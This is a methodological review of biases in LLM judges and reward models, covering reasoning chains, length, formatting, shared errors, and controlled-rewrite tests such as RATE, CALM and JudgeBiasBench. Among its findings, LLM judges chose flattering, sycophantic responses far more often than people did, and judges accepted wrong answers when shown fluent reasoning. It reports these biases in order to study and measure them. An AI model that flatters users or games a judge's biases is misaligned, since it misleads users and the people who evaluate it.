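Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer can make it accept more answers or fewer. They had Qwen3-8B answer factual questions, and only 23.2% of its answers were right. When Qwen3-8B also acted as the judge, it accepted 57.8% of the answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it. Its verdicts were right more often with the reasoning (84.0%, up from 75.8%), although it also rejected more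 correct answers. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model, every judge accepted more answers, including the stronger judges.

When most answers are right, accuracy can hide a judge's failure to reject the wrong ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of the answers were right. Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 40% to about 87%. With the reasoning, the judge accepted 99% of all answers. Evaluators should therefore report the effect of showing the reasoning separately for right and wrong answers.

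To find out what was persuading the judges, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When the statements came at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. They had less effect at the end. Tu and colleagues take this as evidence that judges respond to fluency. But starting with facts about astronomy also makes the reasoning less relevant and rather strange, so a judge might reasonably trust it less.

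Making the four statements false had no consistent additional effect. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell further, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o's rose to 23.4%. The judges had to answer without reasoning first, so judges that work through the problem themselves might be harder to sway. An evaluator can test this by having the judge give its own answer before it sees the candidate's reasoning.

### Spelling out the criterion

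A judge may know all the relevant facts and still choose wrongly because nobody told it how to weigh them. JudgeBench gives the example of a question about the capital of Spain, with the responses "1+1=2" and "Barcelona". It prefers "Barcelona" because that response at least tries to answer the question, and it argues that following the instruction should come before correctness, and correctness before style. A judge told only to choose the more accurate response could justify choosing "1+1=2".

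The test is to write down the missing rule and repeat the judgment. Kumar and colleagues did something similar on 166 answers, varying whether the judge received the question, the source and a list of the requirements. Stating the requirements removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer but didn't help the judge find more errors. All of the improvement in finding errors came from giving the judge the source. This breakdown needs confirmation because they worked it out after seeing the data, and their original prediction had failed.

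A more detailed prompt doesn't always make a judge more accurate. In a separate test of instruction following, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a list of 25 types of requirement. The judge caught 7.7 percentage points more of the violations, but its false-alarm rate rose by 19 points. An evaluator who changes the prompt should therefore also rerun the pairs that the judge got right, to check whether it still gets them right.

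### When different judges make the same errors

If several judges make the same error, an evaluator may suspect that they share a bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines errors shared by two very different kinds of judge. One kind, called a decision model, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The other kind was represented by three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges graded the same material, including essays and dialogue, against the same written criteria.

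Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 errors on graded scales about which the decision model Jev was most confident. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). Some matches would be expected anyway if, for example, every judge tended to grade low. To estimate how many, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each LLM judge gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and correct grade. The expected match rate was 50.3%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of the errors, and asking the original judges for more reasoning didn't help either. A second decision model showed a similar but weaker pattern.

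Agreement among judges is poor evidence that they are right. Adding an LLM judge to check Jev's less confident verdicts improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge in the main comparisons, because the judges were mostly wrong on the same items.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several possible reasons why the judges were wrong on the same items. The judges may read the criteria too literally, not know conventions that the human raters knew, share habits from training, or avoid the highest grades. On essays by English learners, human raters put 36.3% of the grades in the top two levels, while Jev and the LLM judges put no more than 4.2% there. Disagreement among the raters may also explain some of the errors, since they disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their data can't separate these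 causes.

Further tests could, because the explanations predict different results:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conventions | Give the judges the human raters' full instructions | Their grades move toward the raters' grades |
| Shared habits from training | Have untrained people grade from the judges' criteria | The people avoid the judges' errors |
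| Literal reading | Reword the criteria without changing their meaning | The errors disappear |
| Avoiding the highest grade | Add a new level above the current top one | The judges start using the old top level |
| Rater disagreement | Repeat the analysis with new labels from more raters | The shared errors mostly disappear |

Rao and Callison-Burch propose the first two tests, which are more informative together than alone. If untrained people make the same errors as the judges, and both groups improve with the full instructions, the written criteria were probably incomplete. If the people grade well from the original criteria and the judges don't, the criteria were clear enough and the errors come from the judges.

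Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest showing the judges example essays for each grade. An improvement would be useful in practice but harder to interpret, because the examples could either teach a missing convention or override a habit from training. The second decision model's success is similarly hard to interpret. It agreed with the essay raters almost as well as they agreed with one another, using the same written criteria as the other judges. It may have learned how people grade, since its training data included human ratings from another of the benchmarks, but Rao and Callison-Burch don't explain its success.

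## Testing length and formatting with statistics

When a judge keeps making the same error although it has the knowledge, evidence and criteria it needs, bias becomes a likely explanation. The easiest way to look for bias is to study existing verdicts, because nobody has to edit a response or run the judge again. For each pair, the evaluator records which response the judge chose, which one the gold label marks as better, and each response's length and formatting. But long responses differ from short ones in many other ways, so an evaluator using a statistical test can mistake the effect of something else for an effect of length, or miss a real effect of length.

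### Simple tests of length

The crudest test counts how often the judge picks the longer response. The count means little unless the evaluator also knows how often the longer response is right. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which it is right, $a_L$ the judge's accuracy on those pairs, and $a_S$ its accuracy on the pairs where the shorter response is right. The judge then picks the longer response at the rate

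$$W = p\,a_L + (1-p)(1-a_S).$$

A judge can pick the longer response more than half the time without being biased toward length. If the longer response is right in 70% of pairs, and the judge is 80% accurate whether the right response is longer or shorter, it will pick the longer one 62% of the time. A judge that is biased toward length can also pick the longer response exactly half the time, for example if the longer response is right in only 25% of pairs and the judge is 95% accurate on those pairs but 65% accurate on the others.

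Comparing the two accuracies directly avoids this problem. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, a study of judges that assess answers to questions about images, defines length bias as

$$LB = a_L - a_S.$$

The first judge above has a length bias of zero, and the second has a length bias of 30 points. But the formula measures length bias correctly only if the two groups of pairs are equally hard. The mistake in a long wrong answer may be in the middle of a paragraph, where a judge is more likely to miss it. Accuracy would then be lower when the shorter response is right, even for a judge with no preference for longer responses.

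An evaluator can also keep only the pairs whose responses are about equally long, say within 10% of each other. If the judge is wrong on 25% of all pairs and on 24% of these matched pairs, most of its errors probably don't depend on a difference in length. But matching may discard most of the data, and the pairs that remain may be unusual. For example, responses of equal length could be closer in quality, which would make them harder to judge. That difficulty could raise the error rate enough to hide the effect of a length bias.

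### A length effect that comes from bullets

In an invented example, a judge compares 1,000 pairs of responses. In every pair, one response is right and the other wrong, one is longer, and exactly one has bullets. The longer response is right in 50% of pairs and has the bullets in 80%. The table gives the judge's correct verdicts.

| Which response has bullets | Longer response is right | Shorter response is right | Difference |
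|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The right one | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 0 points |
| The wrong one | 60 of 100 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0 points |
| All pairs | 420 of 500 (84%) | 330 of 500 (66%) | 18 points |

In the bottom row, the judge appears to have a substantial length bias, but neither of the rows above shows one. The judge is 90% accurate when the right response has the bullets and 60% accurate when the wrong one does, whichever is longer. Length appears to matter only because the longer response usually has the bullets. The right response has bullets 80% of the time when it is the longer one and 20% of the time when it is the shorter one. Multiplying that difference by the 30-point effect of bullets gives the entire apparent length bias: $(0.80 - 0.20) \times 30 = 18$ points.

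Splitting the pairs into rows becomes impractical with many features, because most rows would contain almost no pairs. Logistic regression handles several features at once by estimating how much each one changes the odds of winning while the others stay fixed. For responses A and B, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \beta_G G + \beta_L L + \beta_F F,$$

where $G$ is 1 if A is right and −1 if B is right, $L$ is 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is longer, and $F$ does the same for bullets. With real data, $L$ would usually be the difference in word count, and there would be separate terms for headings, bold type and lists. The term for the gold label matters because, without it, length would get credit for correctness wherever longer responses are right more often.

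The regression fitted to the table without the bullet term gives a length coefficient of 0.50, which means the odds that a response wins are about 2.7 times as high when it is the longer one. Adding the bullet term reduces the length coefficient to zero and gives bullets a coefficient of 0.90.

The regression rules out length as the cause only because the data included bullets. An evaluator who had counted only words would have attributed the judge's preference to length. The same error would occur with bullets if they were a sign of better organization, which nobody measured.

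Overlapping features can also hide a bias. A second hypothetical judge, given the same mix of pairs, is biased toward bullets and against length. When the right response has the bullets, the judge is 81% accurate if that response is longer and 99% accurate if it is shorter. When the wrong response has the bullets, the judge is 51% accurate if the right response is longer and 69% accurate if it is shorter. In both groups, accuracy is 18 points lower when the right response is longer. But overall, the judge is 75% accurate whether the right response is longer or shorter, so its measured length bias is zero.

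A similar cancellation might explain why Llama 3.3 70B appeared to have no length preference on ordinary pairs in Norman and colleagues' study but strongly preferred padded responses in Soumik's. This could happen if the judge favored length but penalized something else that long responses tend to contain. Effects can also cancel between tasks, for example if a judge favors long essays but short answers to arithmetic questions. Running the regression separately for each task would reveal these opposing effects.

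### Comparing judges with human raters

When the gold label is a human opinion, the evaluator can measure whether judges and people give the same weight to length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a regression called Bridge for this purpose. They assume that each response has a hidden score $Z^h$ for how much people like it, and that the judge's own hidden score is

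$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^{\top}X.$$

$X$ lists features of the response, such as its length, and $\gamma$ holds one coefficient for each feature. For a pair, the hidden scores measure the preference for the second response over the first, and $X$ holds the differences between the two responses' features. A positive coefficient means that the judge values a feature more than people do, and a negative one means that it values the feature less. A coefficient of zero means that they value it equally, so the length coefficient would be zero even if the judge and the human raters shared a strong preference for long responses.

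Nobody can observe $Z^h$ directly, so Maia Polo and colleagues inferred it from the judge's output. They converted the judge's probability of giving each possible verdict into $Z^l$, rearranged the equation to $Z^h = (Z^l - \gamma^{\top}X)/\beta$, and found the coefficients that best predicted the human ratings. If people rate long responses higher than the judge's score would suggest, the coefficient for length is negative.

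Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges on two datasets. BigGen Bench supplied 2,780 responses that people had scored against written criteria, and Chatbot Arena supplied 5,000 single-question comparisons with votes from users. The 47 candidate features included counts of words, headings and bold words, readability formulas, measures of emotional tone, and ratings by GPT-4o-mini of traits such as creativity. Because many of these measure nearly the same thing, the researchers merged the most closely correlated ones, leaving 31 groups for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena. They also adjusted the significance tests for the number of groups. Without this adjustment, 31 tests at the usual 5% level would produce one or two false findings on average, even if the judge and the human raters valued everything equally.

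The length coefficients were negative for every judge on both datasets:

| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Chatbot Arena | Bold text, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | 0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | 0.62 |

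People gave more weight to length than the judges did. On Chatbot Arena, the judges gave more weight to bold text than people did, but on BigGen Bench the coefficients for bold text were close to zero.

The length result doesn't contradict the usual complaint that judges reward length when they shouldn't, because Bridge compares judges with people, who may reward it even more. If people choose the longer response in 65% of pairs and a judge chooses it in 58%, the judge favors length but can still get a negative coefficient. Bridge also holds the other features fixed, so bold text or creativity may explain some of the length preference that would appear in a simple count.

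This finding is harder to reconcile with Dubois and colleagues' result that correcting for length brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to human votes. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to having compared verdicts on individual responses, whereas Dubois and colleagues compared rankings of whole models. The choice of judge doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, also had negative length coefficients (−0.49 on BigGen Bench and −0.90 on Chatbot Arena). Both findings could be true, since people may like longer responses in general and still be less impressed than a judge by a model that lengthens everything it writes.

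The judges' instructions explain at most part of the result. On Chatbot Arena, the prompt for Llama, Selene and Prometheus described a good response as concise and "not verbose or excessive". The GPT judges' prompt had no such instruction, but their length coefficients were also negative.

In the table, GPT-4.1-nano's length coefficient on Chatbot Arena is almost four times as large as GPT-4.1's. Its coefficient for bold text is also about three times as large, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the scale of the coefficients rather than from a larger length discrepancy. When a judge's score predicts the human ratings poorly, the fitted $\beta$ is large, and so are all the coefficients in $\gamma$. A judge whose scores were mostly noise would get a large negative length coefficient wherever people preferred longer responses, even if it had no bias against length. Some of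 the negative coefficients may therefore come from judges whose scores don't reflect what makes the longer responses better.

Maia Polo and colleagues also split the Chatbot Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones. They found no statistically significant differences between judges and people on the technical questions, and suggest that disagreements arise mainly in subjective content. The length coefficients don't support this very well, since GPT-4.1's was −0.60 on technical questions and −0.55 on the others. They acknowledge that the smaller samples made differences harder to detect. Another check, using half of the Chatbot Arena data, detected only 46% of the differences found in the full set, so a coefficient that isn't significant is weak evidence that a feature has no effect.

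### When the regression blames the wrong feature

Merging similar features reduces their overlap but doesn't remove it. On BigGen Bench, three of the remaining groups measured how positive a response sounds. For GPT-4.1-nano, their coefficients were −0.31, 0.24 and 0.27, all statistically significant. It is unclear from these whether the judge values a positive tone more or less than people do, because the regression estimates each one from the responses on which the three measures disagree, and those responses may be unusual.

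Maia Polo and colleagues also tested Bridge on biases they had created. They used GPT-4o-mini in place of the human raters, and the same model with a penalty for one kind of formatting as the judge. When they subtracted the penalty directly from the judge's hidden scores, the regression recovered the penalty almost perfectly.

In a more realistic test, Maia Polo and colleagues told the judge to give lower scores to responses with headings, but the largest coefficient by far was the one for lists, at −3.06. The coefficient for headings was −1.01, with a standard error of 0.71, so the true value could easily have been zero. An evaluator who didn't know about the instruction would have blamed lists and looked for an instruction about them. The researchers think the judge really did penalize lists whichever feature they named, in which case the regression described its behavior correctly.

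A regression can also understate a judge's bias if it controls for features that a language model rated. In the main study, GPT-4o-mini rated the responses for creativity and clarity and was also one of the six judges. If it rates bold text as clearer, controlling for clarity will remove part of the bias that the regression is supposed to measure.

### When length stands in for information

The "length" feature in Bridge combines the numbers of words, characters and sentences with the number of distinct words. Repeating a paragraph raises the word count but not the number of distinct words, while adding facts usually raises both. The length coefficient may therefore partly reflect how people and judges respond to information.

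Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide a model's win rate into two components. The first, desirability, covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic content. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in a response, which depends on length. They conclude from controlled experiments that length affects verdicts by changing the information mass.

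Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which compares a model's response with a reference response from the same range of lengths, so that a model can't win just by writing more. But if length matters because longer responses contain more information, matching on length also removes some real differences in quality. Suppose two responses both say that February 1900 had 28 days, but only one explains the leap-year rule. The explanation makes that response longer, and a user may well find it more useful. A length-matched comparison would leave this pair out, and a regression could attribute the explanation's value to length. A "length-corrected" score might then rate the two responses as equal.

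*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures information separately from length. GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and picked the more informative one, meaning the one with more explanation, context or detail. In a sample from each of two benchmarks, it agreed with human raters on 91% and 94% of pairs. The study then defines informativeness bias in the same way as length bias:

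$$IB = a_{\text{more informative answer is right}} - a_{\text{less informative answer is right}}.$$

| Judge | Accuracy when the more informative answer is right (%) | Accuracy when the less informative answer is right (%) | Informativeness bias (points) | Length bias (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
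| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

Informativeness had the larger effect for every judge, and it could account for all of the length bias, by the same arithmetic as in the bullet example. GPT-4o's length bias of 32.9 is 56% of its informativeness effect of 59.0. The whole bias would therefore follow if the right answer were the more informative one 56 percentage points more often when it was longer than when it was shorter. That is plausible, because informative answers are usually longer.

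In the same study, GPT-4o was also instructed to pad the shorter answer, without adding information, until the two answers were within five words of each other. The informativeness bias of GPT-4o as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.6 to 33.7. Length therefore doesn't explain most of the bias. The decrease may be partly due to length, unless the padding added information despite the instruction.

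Informativeness is less clearly an improper influence. Judging prompts of this kind often include "depth, and level of detail" among their criteria, so a judge that rewards detail is partly following its instructions. The errors come from giving detail more weight than truth, or from failing to recognize that the details are false. GPT-4o's 26.3% is well below the 50% it would get by guessing, so uncertainty alone can't explain it. But a judge that can't check the details might reasonably choose the more detailed answer. Every judge's bias grew when the image was missing, by up to 18.6 points, which suggests that being unable to check contributes to it. The study does give examples, though, in which a judge answered the question correctly by itself and then preferred the wrong answer, but it doesn't report how common they were.

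The mix of pairs in a test set can hide this. In one of the benchmarks, the less informative answer was right in only 32% of pairs, and GPT-4o scored 66.5% overall. If the less informative answer were right in half the pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%, not much better than guessing.

A judge may prefer longer responses because they contain more information. To test this, an evaluator can fit the regression with and without a measure of informativeness. If the length coefficient shrinks when informativeness is included, correcting for length alone would probably penalize useful content along with padding.

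### Ruling out length does not establish quality

Evaluators sometimes find no preference for longer responses and conclude that the judge must be rewarding quality. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) nearly draw this conclusion in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. They developed a method that trains a model to compare pairs of worked solutions to math problems. To test whether the training also improved the model's own reasoning, they compared its solutions with a conventionally trained model's.

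They formed 600 pairs, each with one solution from each model to the same problem. In every pair, the final answers were both right or both wrong. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters judged each pair eight times. For 247 pairs, a majority of its verdicts favored the same solution, and the newly trained model won 140 of those pairs. The judge also favored whichever solution came second by 22 points. Corrected for this, the new model's win rate was 55.9%. It was 49.9% when both answers were right and 64.6% when both were wrong.

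Li and colleagues argue that any preference must come from the quality of the reasoning, since the final answers in a pair were equally correct. They rule out length as an explanation because the pattern is the opposite of what a simple preference for longer solutions would produce. But the judge could still be choosing by length if it favored shorter solutions, and a test for a preference for longer ones would miss this. Its rationales often cited directness as a strength of the new model's correct solutions, which would fit either a preference for brevity or a sound view of good mathematics.

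A more serious problem is that the new model learned from the same judge's written comparisons of solutions, so it may have picked up the judge's preferences, including those for wording or layout that have nothing to do with sound reasoning. A length check can't detect this. Neither can matching the final answers, because two wrong solutions can differ in style as well as in logic.

Li and colleagues have some direct evidence that the judge's verdicts reflect the quality of reasoning. In a separate check, the verdicts matched the majority view of expert annotators 65% to 67% of the time. This supports the quality explanation far better than the length check does, but about a third of the verdicts still differed from the experts' majority view. The overall preference is also small. With 247 pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so a win rate of 55.9% is barely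 distinguishable from an even split.

Reasoning by elimination can't show that the judge rewards quality if the list of other possible causes is incomplete. After length is ruled out, the judge's preferences could still depend on formatting, tone, vocabulary, familiarity or features that nobody has measured. The claim that it rewards quality needs its own test, with a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. For these solutions, mathematicians could mark the first invalid step in each one without knowing which model wrote it. If the judge consistently preferred the solution whose reasoning stayed valid for longer, among solutions of similar length and style, that would be much stronger evidence that it rewards sound reasoning.

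## Testing surface features by editing the responses

A regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured, so an evaluator who suspects that bullets affect the verdict should also remove them and run the judge again. This tests the effect of bullets only if the edit changes nothing else, which is hard to achieve with text.

### How a controlled edit works

The earlier example of 1,000 pairs left 90 stable errors. If the wrong response had bullets and the right one didn't in all 90, the evaluator would proceed as follows.

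1. *Choose a feature and define it narrowly.* The idea may come from a regression, a published list of biases or a program that proposes candidates. "Bulleted lists" is a better target than "good formatting", because two people would make roughly the same edit.
2. *Rewrite one response.* Here the wrong response becomes plain prose. (The same method works for labels attached to a response, such as its author or date.)
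3. *Check that the substance is unchanged.* Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test lists the claims in both versions and looks for anything added, dropped, corrected or softened.
4. *Judge the edited pair in both orders.* A verdict counts as changed only if the judge now picks the right response both times.
5. *Repeat the test with a neutral rewrite.* This version rewords the wrong response but keeps its bullets.

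The last step matters because any rewriting can change a verdict. All 90 pairs started as errors, so every changed verdict will look like an improvement. Suppose removing the bullets corrects 40 verdicts and the neutral rewrite corrects 12, ten of which are among the 40. Bullets are then a good explanation for the 30 errors that were corrected only by removing them. The ten errors that both edits corrected may have had more to do with the wording.

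### Rewriting twice

LLMs can make these edits cheaply, but they tend to change more than they should. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is asked to change. Comparing its rewrite with the original therefore measures the combined effect of the feature and the corrections.

Their solution is to have the LLM rewrite the response a second time, reversing the first change, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have correct spelling, so the typos no longer affect the comparison. Let $R(x, y)$ be a reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $w$ be 1 if the original response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ be rewrites with and without it. The estimated effect for one response is

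$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(x, \text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w = 1,\\ R(x, \text{Re}(y,1)) - R(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w = 0. \end{cases}$$

The average over all responses estimates the feature's overall effect on the score. The average over only the responses that originally had the feature can differ, and is usually more relevant to errors the judge has already made.

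In an invented example, a reward model adds 1.0 point for bullets and subtracts 1.5 for typos. Every original response has typos, and the rewriter always fixes them.

| Original response | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of bullets, single rewrite | Effect of bullets, double rewrite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 4.0 | 6.5 (bullets) | 5.5 (plain) | 6.5 − 4.0 = 2.5 | 6.5 − 5.5 = 1.0 |
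| Bullets | 5.0 | 5.5 (plain) | 6.5 (bullets) | 5.0 − 5.5 = −0.5 | 6.5 − 5.5 = 1.0 |

The single rewrite makes bullets look very valuable in the first row and harmful in the second. If 80% of the responses start out plain, the single rewrite's average estimate is 1.9, almost twice the true effect of 1.0. The double rewrite gives 1.0 in both rows.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again when that version was rewritten to begin with a vowel. A single rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from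 zero.

They then applied the method to leading reward models. The estimated effects of length were much smaller than those from a simple comparison of long and short responses, so they argue that "length bias" may be mainly a product of such comparisons. One model, meant to correct another's length bias, had improved less than it appeared to in the simple comparison, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

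The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't interact with the feature. Typo correction probably meets the first condition, but changing a response's length may not, because an LLM may add facts when it lengthens and drop them when it shortens. Suppose the rewriter in the example also added a useful fact, worth 0.7 points, whenever it added bullets, and removed the fact when it removed them. The double rewrite would then put the effect of bullets at 1.7 points, so evaluators still need to check whether the rewrites changed the substance.

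### Do people prefer the same thing?

Even a clean effect is not necessarily a bias, because people may have the same preference for good reason. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* addresses this by showing the same edited pairs to models and to people. It covers five features:

- *length*, meaning extra words
- *structure*, mainly lists
- *jargon*, meaning unnecessary technical terms
- *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user
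- *vagueness*, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

GPT-4o made 100 pairs for each feature using the double-rewrite method. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about language-processing research. They tested four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

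For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. The study then reports two measures:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is how often the model chooses the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but this skew mostly matched people's preferences. People chose that version about as often, and the models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of pairs. The models favored length more than people did, choosing the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

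For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, and the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Two raters choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the models' choices were almost unrelated to people's. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across the five features.

When tested for flattery, LLM judges chose the more agreeable response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

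Some of these edits changed more than the intended feature. In the study's example of lengthening, the longer version of an answer about exercise adds that sessions should last 30 minutes and that cortisol falls. In its main example of vagueness, the vague response is a series of labeled points and the specific one is continuous prose, so a judge that favors lists would also prefer the vague response. Judges disagree with people either way, but vagueness may not be the only cause.

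### Tracing a bias to training data

The researchers looked for an explanation in the preference data used to train all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, they examined those where only one response had a given feature. The structured response was preferred in 65.5% of the pairs that differed in structure, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of those that differed in jargon. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* concludes that reward models can turn slight imbalances in their data into strong preferences.

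This is plausible for jargon but less so for length. In the training sample, length was related to people's choices in much the same way as in the edited pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. The labels therefore gave the models no obvious reason to favor longer responses. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on the original data and once on data without the imbalance.

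The researchers instead tried to repair the models by training them further on counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, leaving the original choice marked as better. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
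|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. In the length pairs, the models chose the longer version much less often but still disagreed with people almost as much as before. Choosing long responses as often as people do doesn't help much if the model chooses them in pairs where people prefer the shorter one. The results for structure and sycophancy may be slightly worse because the added pairs always present the feature as a fault, and the models weren't already favoring either feature too much.

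The repair shows that training data can weaken a preference, but not that the original data created it, since counterexamples could also weaken a preference that a model acquired elsewhere.

### Testing many biases at once

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this kind of test for twelve types of bias. Their framework, CALM, uses an LLM to make many of the edits.

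| Bias type | What the test changes or compares |
|---|---|
| Position | The order of the responses |
| Verbosity | Length, without new information |
| Compassion-fade | Whether the judge sees the names of well-known models |
| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer one response |
| Distraction | An irrelevant detail about one response's author |
| Fallacy-oversight | Errors in the reasoning behind an answer |
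| Authority | An invented citation |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone |
| Diversity | A claim that the author belongs to a particular group |
| Chain-of-thought | An instruction to solve the question first |
| Self-enhancement | Scores for the judge's own responses and for others |
| Refinement-aware | Whether the judge knows that a response is a revision |

For most of these, Ye and colleagues mainly measure the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. They also report a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge repeats the comparison without an edit. The consistency rate is essential for interpreting the robustness rate, because if a judge keeps 85% of its verdicts after an edit but only 90% on repetition, most of the changes may be noise. Across six judges, they found that advanced models did well overall but still had significant biases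 on some tasks.

Zhou and colleagues object that a robustness rate doesn't involve a gold label, so a verdict that changes from wrong to right counts against the judge. They also argue that fallacy-oversight is not a bias, because a judge that misses a mistake in the reasoning has misjudged the quality of the response. Their own test set, JudgeBiasBench, leaves it out and counts only verdicts that were correct before the edit:

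$$BSR = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the edit and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the edit}}.$$

The bias sensitivity rate is based on the idea that a judge which chose correctly at first had the knowledge to do so, so any mistake after the edit must come from the edit. But a judge can also be right at first by luck.

JudgeBiasBench also covers twelve biases. Seven correspond to types in CALM, with gender and race both falling under diversity. The rest include attractive formatting (labeled "beauty"), confident tone, flattery and needless detail. Zhou and colleagues started with 500 human-labeled pairs for each bias. For style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the worse response and removed it from the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged most of the edited pairs again, and the researchers discarded any pair where its judgment no longer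 matched the human label. Only 291 of the 500 pairs for length remained.

The filter removes pairs in which the edit damaged the better response, but it also removes pairs in which the edit caused Gemini 2.5 Pro to misjudge them. Results on the test set may therefore understate any bias that other judges share with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Judge | Length (%) | Formatting (%) | Citations (%) | All biases (%) |
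|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4 | 50.2 | 12.4 | 23.0 |

The last two rows are reward models, and their final column covers only the nine biases that apply to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate of the 18 judges, and Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically for judging, had the highest. For Claude and both reward models, formatting reversed more of the correct verdicts than length did.

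The rates also include changes that have nothing to do with bias. After the edits, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias. For the Skywork model they were 288 and 243, a difference that could be chance. A reward model gives the same text practically the same score every time, so Skywork's 243 corrected verdicts must come from the edits themselves. They suggest that the rewriting changed other things that affected the model's scores. A comparison with neutral rewrites would have shown how large that effect was.

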